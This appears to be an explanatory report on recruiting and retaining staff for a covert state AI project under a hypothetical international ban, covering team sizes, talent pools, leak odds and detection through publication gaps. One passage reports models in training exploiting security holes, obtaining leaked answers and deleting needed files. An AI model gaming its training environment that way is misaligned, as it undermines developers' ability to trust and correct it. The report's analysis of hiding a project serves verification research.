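# Recruiting and retaining researchers for a secret AI project

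## What a secret AI project is and why its staff matters

A secret AI project is an attempt to build advanced artificial intelligence while hiding the attempt from outsiders, especially other governments. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of international limits on AI. If several states agreed to stop developing more capable AI because they feared what it might do, one of them might consider continuing in secret because it distrusted the others or hoped to get ahead of them. It would need computer chips, buildings, electricity and money. It would also need people who know how to do the work, and it could not hire them openly.

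No agreement of that kind exists as of December 2026, though the subject has moved closer to diplomacy. In September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) for the news site Axios. Two weeks later the United States and China agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a rule governs how armies use AI and doesn't limit what either country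 can build. Bessent added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

### Covert, classified and private work

Hiding what a project does is different from hiding that it exists. The content of a classified project is secret by law, but its existence may be public knowledge, as with American nuclear weapons work. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret by default, even when a private citizen comes up with it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues discuss this "born secret" doctrine in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) as a precedent for controlling AI research. The existence of the US nuclear weapons program is public, however, and its weapons laboratories can advertise jobs under their own names.

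A company with trade secrets hides less than a secret project does. When Scher and colleagues tried to count the industry's researchers, they found that the American developers Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough for outsiders to count the technical staff behind their models. But both firms sell their products to the public and recruit openly.

A covert project hides its existence. North Korea, for example, produced plutonium without declaring it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, called for a special inspection after receiving intelligence about it. Covert projects are nearly always classified too, but most classified projects are not covert, and the difference matters a great deal for staffing. A classified laboratory can tell candidates what sort of place it is, and they can later tell other employers where they worked. Each time a covert project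 allows either disclosure, it reveals some evidence that it exists.

### How a frontier model is built

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached at the time. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers set these parameters by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring how far its output is from the target, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Pre-training comes first and uses enormous general collections of text and other data. Post-training then shapes the model further, for instance by rewarding it when it solves a programming problem correctly.

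An AI project needs data, computing power and algorithms, and different people look after each. Data specialists collect and clean the training material, and generate more when it runs short. Construction crews and technicians build and maintain the data centers. Systems engineers write the software that splits a single training run across thousands of chips and restarts it when some of them fail. Researchers work on the algorithms, meaning the network's design and its training procedure. The contributor lists that developers publish probably leave out many of these people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, mention data-center staff, suppliers' employees and product staff. Any of them might notice something odd about a hidden project.

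Researchers spend much of their time on experiments. Someone has an idea for a more efficient training method, tries it on a small model, and if it looks good tries it on larger ones, since many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. The early steps need little equipment. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites Peter Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3 had taken less computing capacity than eight H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

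A full training run is the last and largest step in the process. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴. Under good conditions, sixteen H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and at the same rate per chip a thousand would need about twelve days. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate a data center of 10,000 such chips from its physical footprint and power demand. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Searching for hardware therefore works best against the full training run and worst against the research that comes before it. That research needs researchers at any scale, which is the main reason to look at staff.

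### A draft agreement and who might break it

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley have drafted a complete agreement that states might sign. They want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. Their draft is therefore ambitious, and they say the political will for it is missing, but it is useful here because it is specific.

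The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and oversee a technical body. Parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every group of linked chips more powerful than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in declared facilities that inspectors could visit.

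Limits on chips would not work for long by themselves, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than 4 × 10²² after three years, well inside the permitted range. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips.

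Verifying a research ban requires monitoring people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on the banned topics, track where they now worked, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers, members of a project who report its violations, would get asylum for themselves and their families and safe passage out of the country, and no confidentiality contract could legally prevent them from speaking. A country would also have to open suspected sites to challenge inspections within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year.

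The Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could veto a visit to its own territory. Baker and colleagues note that other states could presume guilt from a refusal to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Still, the two countries best placed to run a secret project would also be the best protected against surprise visits. Detecting a secret project in either country would depend heavily on spies, intercepted communications and insiders willing to talk.

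Scher uses this draft as the setting for a study of how to verify the research ban, and considers three kinds of violator. The first is a covert state project that is highly competent at security and may have secret data centers. Inspectors may not suspect that it exists. The second is an established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is very capable and generally law-abiding. Inspectors know where to find such a company and only have to check what its people are doing. The third is rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, who may be motivated by ideology. If they made any progress, it would probably be slow or come from an entirely new approach to AI.

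This report is mainly about covert projects run by states. A state has the money to build at scale and the power to punish staff who talk, but it also has the most people to find and keep quiet. A company hiding such work from its own government would face much the same hiring problem with weaker means of enforcing silence, while a lone academic has nobody to recruit. Established developers matter here mostly because they employ the people a covert project would want.

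### The argument from staffing

Several writers on verification regard people as a weak point of any hidden project. Baker and colleagues rest a whole family of methods on the difficulty of getting large groups to collude without a leak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or to chip design and manufacture at hundreds to thousands, and suggests that governments could confirm that these people were not working on covert national projects. Put as a chain of premises, the argument goes like this:

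1. Building a frontier model takes hundreds of skilled people.
2. Few people in the world qualify, and those who do are visible.
3. The demands of secrecy remove many of them and slow the work of the rest.
4. Each person added to the project raises the chance that outsiders discover it.

A hidden project must therefore be smaller, slower or less secret than an open one. The staffing penalty of secrecy is the people, time and quality of work that the project loses by hiding. A government can keep the team tiny and accept delay, or hire widely and accept the risk of exposure.

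Each of the premises can be disputed. The figure of hundreds comes from the contributor lists of companies that were hiring freely and racing each other, and fewer people might have been enough. The claim that few people qualify depends on who counts as qualified. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the relevant researchers, but the range runs from thousands, for technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, for all software engineers.

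Scher's informal guess, which Scher calls speculative, is that making frontier research a crime would reduce the total effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. That estimate covers the law's deterrent effect on everybody. A government that breaks the agreement might lose far fewer researchers because it can promise its own that nobody at home will prosecute them, though foreigners would have less reason to trust that promise.

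A simple model illustrates the premise about exposure. Let p be the chance that any one member gives the project away in a given year, and assume that members act independently. With n members over t years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ. If p is one in a thousand, the risk in the first year is about 10 percent for a project of 100 people and 63 percent for a project of 1,000. For 500 people over five years, it is 92 percent. But the one in a thousand is invented for the example, and the result depends heavily on it. At one in a hundred thousand, the risk for 500 people over five years is about 2.5 percent. Members also don't act independently, since a single grievance can turn a whole team against the project, and strict surveillance lowers the odds for everyone at once. A leak also exposes the project only if it reaches somebody who believes it.

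Under a working agreement, there would be no open projects at the frontier, so a secret project could be much slower than an open one and still take the lead. Even a covert team moving at a tenth of the usual speed would pull ahead of competitors who had stopped. How much the difficulty of staffing a secret project protects anyone therefore depends on whether it delays the project long enough for other states to find it and act.

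Two replies are more serious than these quibbles. One is that states have kept very large staffs secret before, and the most common example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If such programs stayed hidden from the governments that mattered, then p can be very small even when n is huge, and the exposure premise is much weaker. Baker and colleagues concede a more modest version of this point, that a violator might involve only a small group of well-vetted and closely watched people.

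The other reply is that AI may do the work instead, which would reduce the need for hundreds of skilled people. Scher expects that once AI systems are good enough at research, a covert project will need only computing power and no longer human experts. Copies of an AI system are also much harder to detect than human researchers. Baker and colleagues answer that some people could remain even then, including the organization's leaders, the crews who build and maintain its data centers, and the staff who oversee the AI systems. Those people could still leak. But a government could find most of them among its own officials and contractors, so automation would make hiring easier well before it removed the risk of exposure.

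## How many people it takes to build a frontier model

People who argue about team sizes often mix up four different headcounts that a model can have. For OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, Baker and colleagues counted 85 core contributors in the technical report, the people OpenAI credited as central to the work. Including everyone else the company credited, the total was 287. OpenAI's whole staff was 375 in February 2023, according to The Information, a technology news site. An unknown number of people outside the company also contributed. OpenAI thanked Microsoft's cloud division for designing and managing the computers, apparently without naming the people who did it.

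In 2023 the credited contributors equaled about three-quarters of OpenAI's staff, so it hardly mattered which of the two numbers one used. The choice matters a lot today, because many of the jobs at such companies now involve selling AI rather than building it. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that in March sales and related work made up 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, while research made up 12 and 7 percent. If Anthropic's staff divided the same way, about 640 of them would be researchers. This is only a rough estimate, because openings reflect where a company is short of people.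 A covert project has no customers, so it doesn't need a sales force.

Published staff totals are rough as well. The research institute Epoch AI compiles its database *AI companies* from company statements and press reports. The database covers full-time permanent staff and leaves out part-time data contractors. Its Google figure covers only the main AI division, so it may exclude the kinds of support staff included in OpenAI's total. OpenAI and Anthropic release numbers irregularly, so Epoch AI has filled the gaps by assuming that recent growth continued. Market-research firms often report larger staffs than the press does, according to *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, and they don't publish their methods.

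The outside workforce is the hardest to count. It includes the people who write and grade training examples by hand, chip designers, construction crews and data-center technicians. Developers differ in how much of this work they do in-house. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings for human data work at xAI and no dedicated ones at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which tend to buy such work from contractors or hire for it less visibly. OpenAI had 21 openings for people to develop its own chips. Anthropic had none, but it was hiring people to direct the outside firms that design and build its data centers. A secret project can't outsource as freely, because it has to bring such people inside or buy from suppliers without telling them what the purchase is for.

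### Contributor lists since GPT-4

Other American developers credited more people than OpenAI did. Baker and colleagues counted 222 core contributors out of 529 for Meta's Llama 3, and 712 out of 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. They warn that the companies define these terms differently, and the proportions support this, since Google classed 57 percent of its contributors as core and OpenAI only 30 percent. Gemini probably did not need eight times as many central people as GPT-4, as the core counts would suggest.

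Chinese developers' lists are mostly shorter. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists at least 94 researchers and engineers and, separately, at least 19 data annotators. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), published in June, has at least 166 authors. The team seems to be growing quickly. DeepSeek lists its researchers and engineers alphabetically by first name, and those from A to H number 40 for V3.2, 50 for V4 and 83 for V4.1-Flash, which followed in September. If the rest of the list grew at the same rate, well over 200 people worked on V4.1-Flash.

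DeepSeek has come close to the American leaders with teams of this size. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, V4.1-Flash solved 74.2 percent of the tasks, against 74.0 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It scored well below Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, with 31.2 percent against 51.8 percent.

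Two other Chinese developers work at a similar scale. The 2025 paper on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has more than 100 authors, judging by its entry in the references of *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026). Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) credits more than 80 people outside the core group. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), on a Z.ai model that handles images as well as text, lists 28 core contributors and 59 others.

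The shortest contributor lists come from South Korea, where the government is supporting a national effort to build large models. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists 25 core contributors and 35 others. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), on the successor model, lists only 43 people: 18 worked on the model, 20 on data, two on computing infrastructure and three on business and compliance.

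### Why followers need fewer people than leaders

A leader tries to build a better model than any that exists, while a follower tries to reproduce what somebody else has done. The leader has to find out what works, and developers' computing bills reflect the cost of that search. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used estimates or disclosures of what three developers spent on research computing. They then calculated the cost of the final training runs from the FLOP each model took, the speed of the chips and the hourly price of renting them.

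Final runs took 9.6 percent of the money at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Staff time needn't follow these proportions exactly. A fairly small crew can watch over a final run that occupies a great many chips, so this other work may well take an even larger share of staff time than of computing.

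A developer behind the frontier can skip some of the research, because papers, gossip and researchers who change employers all spread ideas. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several other laboratories also had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering.

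Followers can also train their models on a leader's outputs, which engineers loosely call distillation. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, though probably less than tenfold. The follower should also need fewer people, since the leader's model does some of the work that data specialists would otherwise do.

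It can't do everything, because a model usually still has to practice on tasks by trial and error, and somebody must do the fiddly work of building the software environments for that practice. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that, while training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek's engineers frequently caught models exploiting security holes, obtaining leaked answers, or deleting files their environment needed to run. The engineers had to restrict what models could do in each environment separately.

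The spending figures only weakly support the idea that followers skip much of the search. If they did, final runs should take a clearly larger share of their budgets than of OpenAI's. MiniMax's share is clearly larger, but Z.ai's barely differs from OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 percent if its video models are left out of the final runs, though that figure is probably too low because the total still includes research spending on those models.

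The short Chinese contributor lists look like better evidence, but smaller budgets could also explain them. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so it has less work for additional researchers.

If an agreement stopped open development, a secret project would eventually lose the follower's advantage, because no new models would come out to imitate. The project could still start from everything developers had published before the halt, including finished models. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, in October 2026 the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking skills. A government that only wanted something near last year's capability might therefore need no training team.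 To go further, it would need a team that could do the same work as a leading developer's.

### A worked estimate

One way to estimate the size of such a team is to add up two teams whose members are listed publicly. The Korean A.X K2 team trained a general model, and a team at the Chinese company StepFun turned a model into an agent that carries out research tasks. A current frontier model needs both kinds of work. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 people at StepFun for research and data, 19 for evaluation and 17 for infrastructure. The two teams total 101 people, excluding the three business and compliance staff on the Korean team.

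The rest of the estimate needs some assumptions:

1. StepFun's 25 people for research and data all count as researchers. With the 18 Koreans who worked on the model, that makes 43.
2. Another 20 people write and check training examples by hand, about as many as DeepSeek named for V3.2.
3. The data center has four posts that somebody must fill day and night. A week has 168 hours, so each post takes 4.2 people working 40 hours, or about five after allowing for leave and illness. That makes 20 technicians.
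4. There is one manager or administrator for every ten other people.
5. A follower works on one approach to each problem, because it knows roughly what succeeded. A leader tries five at once and needs five times as many researchers.
6. The leader's other functions triple in size, since more experiments need more data, tests and machines.

The estimate leaves out guards, security officers, construction crews and chipmakers.

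| Function | Matching last year's frontier | Trying to lead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research on models and training | 43 | 215 |
| Collecting and preparing data | 20 | 60 |
| Writing and checking examples | 20 | 60 |
| Evaluation | 19 | 57 |
| Training software and computing systems | 19 | 57 |
| Data-center operation | 20 | 60 |
| Management and administration | 14 | 51 |
| **Total** | **155** | **560** |

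Researchers make up little more than a quarter of the follower's team, and most of the others carry out existing procedures. In the leader's team, research is more than three times as large as any other function, and the total depends mainly on how many approaches the project tries at once. The leader needs 465 people to try three approaches and 796 to try ten. Doubling its data-center crew adds only 66 people, including managers. Supporting functions do matter when they all change together. If they all stayed at the follower's size, the leader would need 344 people.

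The choice of five approaches is a guess. For each dollar of final training, OpenAI spent only 2.8 times as much on the search as MiniMax and 1.3 times as much as Z.ai, which suggests a lower number. But OpenAI's total budget for research computing in 2024 was about $5 billion, roughly 35 times what MiniMax spent in 2025, which suggests a higher one. Five at least gives a plausible team size of 215 researchers, close to the 222 core contributors Meta credited for Llama 3.

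The follower's total is more likely to be too low than too high, because a team assembled from these two lists might not reach last year's frontier. DeepSeek, which has come closer to that frontier than most, credited at least 166 people for V4.

### The smallest credible team

The 43 names on A.X K2 count against the staffing argument, which assumes that a frontier model takes hundreds of skilled people. However, that team could build on an earlier model that had taken 60 people, and government agencies supported its work, including the data. Its two infrastructure staff could hardly have kept a large group of computers running day and night by themselves, so other people must have done much of that work. MiniMax, as Denain and Wu note, rents all its research computing from cloud companies, so other firms' technicians look after the machines. A covert project would have to get such help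 from its own staff or from state companies. The smallest team that could credibly follow the frontier seems to be 100 to 150 people.

Small companies have also led, or come close. OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees shortly before GPT-4 came out. Anthropic started 2023 with 85 people and had 300 later that year, according to The Information. Frontier models were much less advanced then, but those companies lacked the published methods a project could use now and had nothing like today's AI agents to write their code.

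The premise therefore holds for a project that wants to lead as fast as a company racing its competitors. For a project that only wants to follow, "hundreds" is somewhat too high. "Skilled" also covers very different kinds of workers. The follower in the estimate needs 43 researchers, and a state could recruit many of the technicians, annotators and administrators from ordinary industries. How hard the researchers are to find depends on how many people in the world can do that work.

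If everybody else had stopped, a covert project could keep the follower's 43 researchers and hold its staff at 155 by trying the five approaches one after another. It would take about five years to do what the larger team does in one. This estimate is crude, because research doesn't divide so neatly and a small team might pick the right approach first.

Keeping the team small could make the project easier to discover. The small team accumulates 775 person-years and the large one 560, because technicians and annotators stay on the payroll while the researchers work through their list. In the previous section's model of leaks, with its invented rate of one in a thousand per person each year, the total risk is 54 percent for the small team and 43 percent for the large one. A government might still prefer the small team because 155 people are easier to vet and watch than 560. The small team's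 total risk would be lower only if closer supervision cut each person's yearly risk by more than about 28 percent.

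## How many people could do the work, and how visible they are

The size of the talent pool for frontier AI work depends mostly on how much skill one requires. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors that six developers credited on a recent model, 2,708 in all, and raised the total to allow for companies that publish no such list. Google's list for Gemini 1.5 supplied 1,135 of those names, so the estimate depends a good deal on how generously Google gives credit. The lists also date from 2024 and 2025, and several of the companies have grown a lot since.

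A looser definition includes anyone who does AI research. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026). Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. They also count 47 million professional software developers and roughly a million employees at the main AI hardware companies, though perhaps only a few thousand of those employees are crucial researchers. The table compares these groups with the 43 researchers in the previous section's follower team and the 215 in its leading team.

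| Who counts as able to do the work | Number of people | Share a follower needs | Share a leader needs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Authors at NeurIPS 2025 | 25,677 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | 1,000,000 | under 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Professional software developers | 47,000,000 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

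The bottom row is not useful for planning because most software developers have never trained a large model. The top row is too strict because it leaves out everyone who works elsewhere but could learn the job in a few months. Scher's overall figure of tens of thousands matches the conference rows, where even a leading team would need less than 1 percent of the pool.

Far fewer people could direct the work. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research laboratory, said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. Scher and colleagues cite this as evidence that a group in the hundreds is critical to the frontier, though it is one person's impression. A project would need only a few such people to decide which experiments to fund, but a project trying to lead the field might do badly without any.

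### What high pay says about scarcity

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. Both men had a stake in the matter, but even by Bosworth's account, Meta was offering extraordinary sums to individual researchers.

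Offers like these would make sense even if thousands of people were almost as good. In 2024, if one researcher's judgment had made OpenAI's $5 billion of research computing 2 percent more productive than the next candidate's, that researcher would have been worth an extra $100 million. Top pay therefore depends on how much money a few decisions affect, and it's weak evidence about how many people can write training software competently.

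A better test is whether teams with fewer stars succeed. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, compared the citation records of DeepSeek's authors with those of the 265 people whom OpenAI credited on its reasoning model o1. OpenAI's authors averaged 4,403 citations and DeepSeek's just over 1,000, but the medians were much closer, at 338 and 249. OpenAI had a few very highly cited people, while the typical members of the two teams had similar records, and DeepSeek soon had a reasoning model too. Citations are a poor measure of engineering skill, and DeepSeek was following OpenAI's lead. Still, the objection to inferring scarcity from pay seems right, at least for a follower.

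An agreement that halted frontier development would also end the competition to hire researchers. Thousands of specialists would have to find other work, and a covert project could probably hire good people for far less than Meta offered. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs, for fear of where their skills might otherwise go. Without a similar program, a halt would give a secret project more potential recruits, though some who could do the work would refuse because it had become a crime.

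### Where the researchers live

No government can draw on the whole world's researchers. The Carnegie Endowment traced more than 10,000 of the 2025 NeurIPS authors and found 41 percent working in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022 the shares were 27 and 46 percent, though from a much smaller sample. If the 2025 shares hold for all 25,677 authors, about 10,500 work in China, 8,700 in the United States and 6,400 everywhere else.

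A leading team's 215 researchers would be about 2 percent of the conference authors in either China or the United States. Many of these authors are students or specialists who have never worked on a big model. If only one in ten could do frontier work, the team would need a fifth of the qualified people in China or a quarter of those in the United States, and recruiting that many quietly would be hard. A follower would need only 4 or 5 percent. A smaller country with 1 percent of the world's authors has about 257, so a leading team would take most of them even if all were qualified. A shortage of qualified people would therefore be a strong constraint on most governments, but a fairly weak one on China and the United States, the two that matter most.

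China's lead is wider under a looser definition. The analytics company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

One widely repeated figure from the Carnegie study is easy to misread. The New York Times cited it in an October 2026 story, which The Straits Times also ran as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, the story said, only one person in China had made the opposite journey. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes that one person as having moved from the United States to China.

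The study counts NeurIPS authors by where they took their first degree and where they worked in 2025. For each author with an American first degree who worked in China, 30 authors with a Chinese first degree worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio covers everyone abroad in 2025, however long ago they moved, so it doesn't measure one year's migration. It also doesn't account for citizenship. A Chinese graduate who goes home after ten years in California drops out of the count of Chinese graduates in the United States but isn't counted as an American moving to China.

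The ratio is therefore evidence that China attracts few foreigners, but it is little help in judging whether China can keep or win back its own graduates. The study found that 69 percent of authors with a Chinese first degree worked in China, up from 57 percent three years earlier. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggests that more jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules are likely reasons for the increase.

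These percentages also imply that a much larger share of researchers in China than in the United States are home-trained. Authors with a Chinese first degree made up 57 percent of the sample, and 69 percent of them stayed in China, so well over 90 percent of the researchers working there took their first degree there. Authors with an American first degree made up only 13 percent of the sample. Although 89 percent of them stayed, they were only about a third of the researchers working in the United States. A secret project that could use only home-trained people would therefore lose most of its pool in the United States but very little in China. However, security rules usually depend on citizenship, and a first degree is only a rough guide to that.

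### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

Conference authors might still be the wrong people to count, since writing a good paper is different from building a frontier model. Zegart and Johnston studied people who had built one. They searched OpenAlex, a public catalog of research, for the 223 contributors to DeepSeek's first five papers and found institutional affiliations for 201 of them. Of those, 111 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and only 49 had ever had an American affiliation. Most of the 49 had stayed in the United States for one year.

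Some of the 111 home-trained people were not researchers. About three-quarters of the people listed as authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper worked in research and engineering, and the rest mostly labeled data or handled business matters. If the same proportion applied to the 111, about 80 would be technical staff, nearly twice what the follower team needs. China could evidently staff a follower team without anyone who had studied or worked abroad.

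In June 2026 the same two researchers published an update for the Hoover Institution that covered seven papers and 356people. The share with wholly Chinese careers was 53.5 percent, slightly lower than before, but only ten of the 31 people who contributed to all seven papers were in that group. Foreign experience seems to be more common among the team's core members than among the rest. A Chinese project that distrusted anyone with foreign ties could fill most of its posts and still lose up to two-thirds of the people hardest to replace.

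OpenAlex can confuse researchers who share a name, as many Chinese researchers do. The first study lists DeepSeek authors as working in 2025 at Boston Children's Hospital and at Otsuka, a drug company. Some of these are probably namesakes. Such errors would mostly add foreign affiliations the real person never had, so the true share of home-trained staff may well be higher.

### Why a missing researcher can attract attention

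Both research teams worked from public records. A scientific paper lists its authors, their employers and a date. Conference programs show who spoke and on what. Code-sharing sites record when each person last contributed, and many researchers keep their job history up to date on professional networking sites. Zegart and Johnston rebuilt about 200 careers with a free catalog and some scripts, and the Carnegie study used AI tools to trace fifty times as many. An intelligence service could do the same for everyone in the field and then watch for people who stop appearing in the records.

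Many researchers stop publishing for ordinary reasons, such as joining a bank after a doctorate, becoming a manager or having children. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the 10,500 NeurIPS authors in China stops publishing in a normal year, or 1,050 people. A follower project that took 43 more would raise that number by 4 percent, which nobody would notice. A leading project would raise it by 20 percent, which somebody might notice, but an analyst still couldn't tell from the total which of the missing people were working in secret. It would be much more suspicious if thirty of them had all studied how to split a training run between distant data centers and had often written papers together.

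The records also have gaps. Zegart and Johnston found no affiliation for 22 of the 223 people in their first study and for 85 of the 356, nearly a quarter, in the update. The share may have grown because newer staff are younger and had published less before they joined. Whatever the cause, a watch list built from old papers would have missed many of them.

### Georgy Flyorov and the missing fission papers

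The best-known case of someone noticing such a silence comes from nuclear physics. After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, physicists published nearly a hundred papers on fission within about a year. A few of them wanted to stop publishing. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York who feared a German bomb, tried in early 1939 to persuade his colleagues to withhold their results. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Fermi later agreed to go along with a majority, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris kept publishing, partly because it didn't believe everyone else would keep quiet. It took more than a year for the physicists' self-censorship to become fairly complete.

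Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms can split spontaneously, was a lieutenant in the Soviet forces by 1942. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he got hold of some recent foreign journals and saw that they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

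He was right, but the Soviet government already had better evidence. The historian David Holloway says in an Atomic Heritage Foundation interview that a spy's copy of a secret British report had reached Moscow in October 1941. The report said that a bomb was feasible and gave the amount of enriched uranium it would take. Nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the material was a trap. Stalin ordered a project on September 28, 1942, after separate intelligence arrived about German work. According to Scientific Russia, Flyorov returned from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed the Western effort.

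The missing papers were grounds for guessing that a project existed, but Soviet leaders needed spies to learn where it was, how many people it employed and how close it was to a weapon. The warning also didn't lead to a quick response. According to Holloway, the Soviet project was still small in May 1945, when its leaders asked for another 400 people, and Stalin turned it into a crash program only after Hiroshima.

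The pattern Flyorov noticed was also unusually easy to spot. Fission had been a crowded and exciting subject, and then papers on it stopped appearing in several countries at once. War work such as radar could have explained why some physicists had stopped publishing, but it was a less natural explanation for why a whole topic had disappeared. Flyorov was an expert on fission, so he knew what should have been in the journals.

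### How much silence reveals today

AI companies have made that pattern harder to see. When a well-known academic joins a company and stops publishing, trade secrets are enough to explain it. The Carnegie study hints at how common this may be. Google ranked first among institutions for top AI talent in 2022, but Peking University ranked first in 2025. Google's researchers may have been publishing less at NeurIPS, or Chinese universities may have grown fast enough to overtake Google without any change in its publishing habits.

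Companies that hide their methods often still name their people. OpenAI credited 470 contributors on GPT-5, and 凤凰网 reports that The Economist used the credits to work out that 15 percent of them had a degree from a Chinese university. The same article mentions a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Outsiders can often find out who works at a developer even when they can't learn what those people do. Researchers who are missing from both the journals and every company's credits are rarer and more notable.

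An agreement that banned frontier research would remove much of the remaining contrast between researchers who join a secret project and their peers, because the whole field would lawfully stop publishing at the same time. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely reads the scientific literature for signs of nuclear work, and thinks inspectors could easily do the same for AI. Scher expects this to work mainly against people who break the rules openly, for instance by publishing forbidden results out of conviction.

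Inspectors looking for a covert project would learn more from what researchers had moved on to. If someone who used to train frontier models now publishes on medical imaging or teaches undergraduates, that work explains at least part of their week. Inspectors should interview those with the same background and no visible occupation. To do this, they would need a list of people with the skills, compiled before the halt, while researchers still sign their work. The list would go out of date because it would omit students who finished their training after the halt and so never published on frontier models.

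## Nationality restrictions and security vetting

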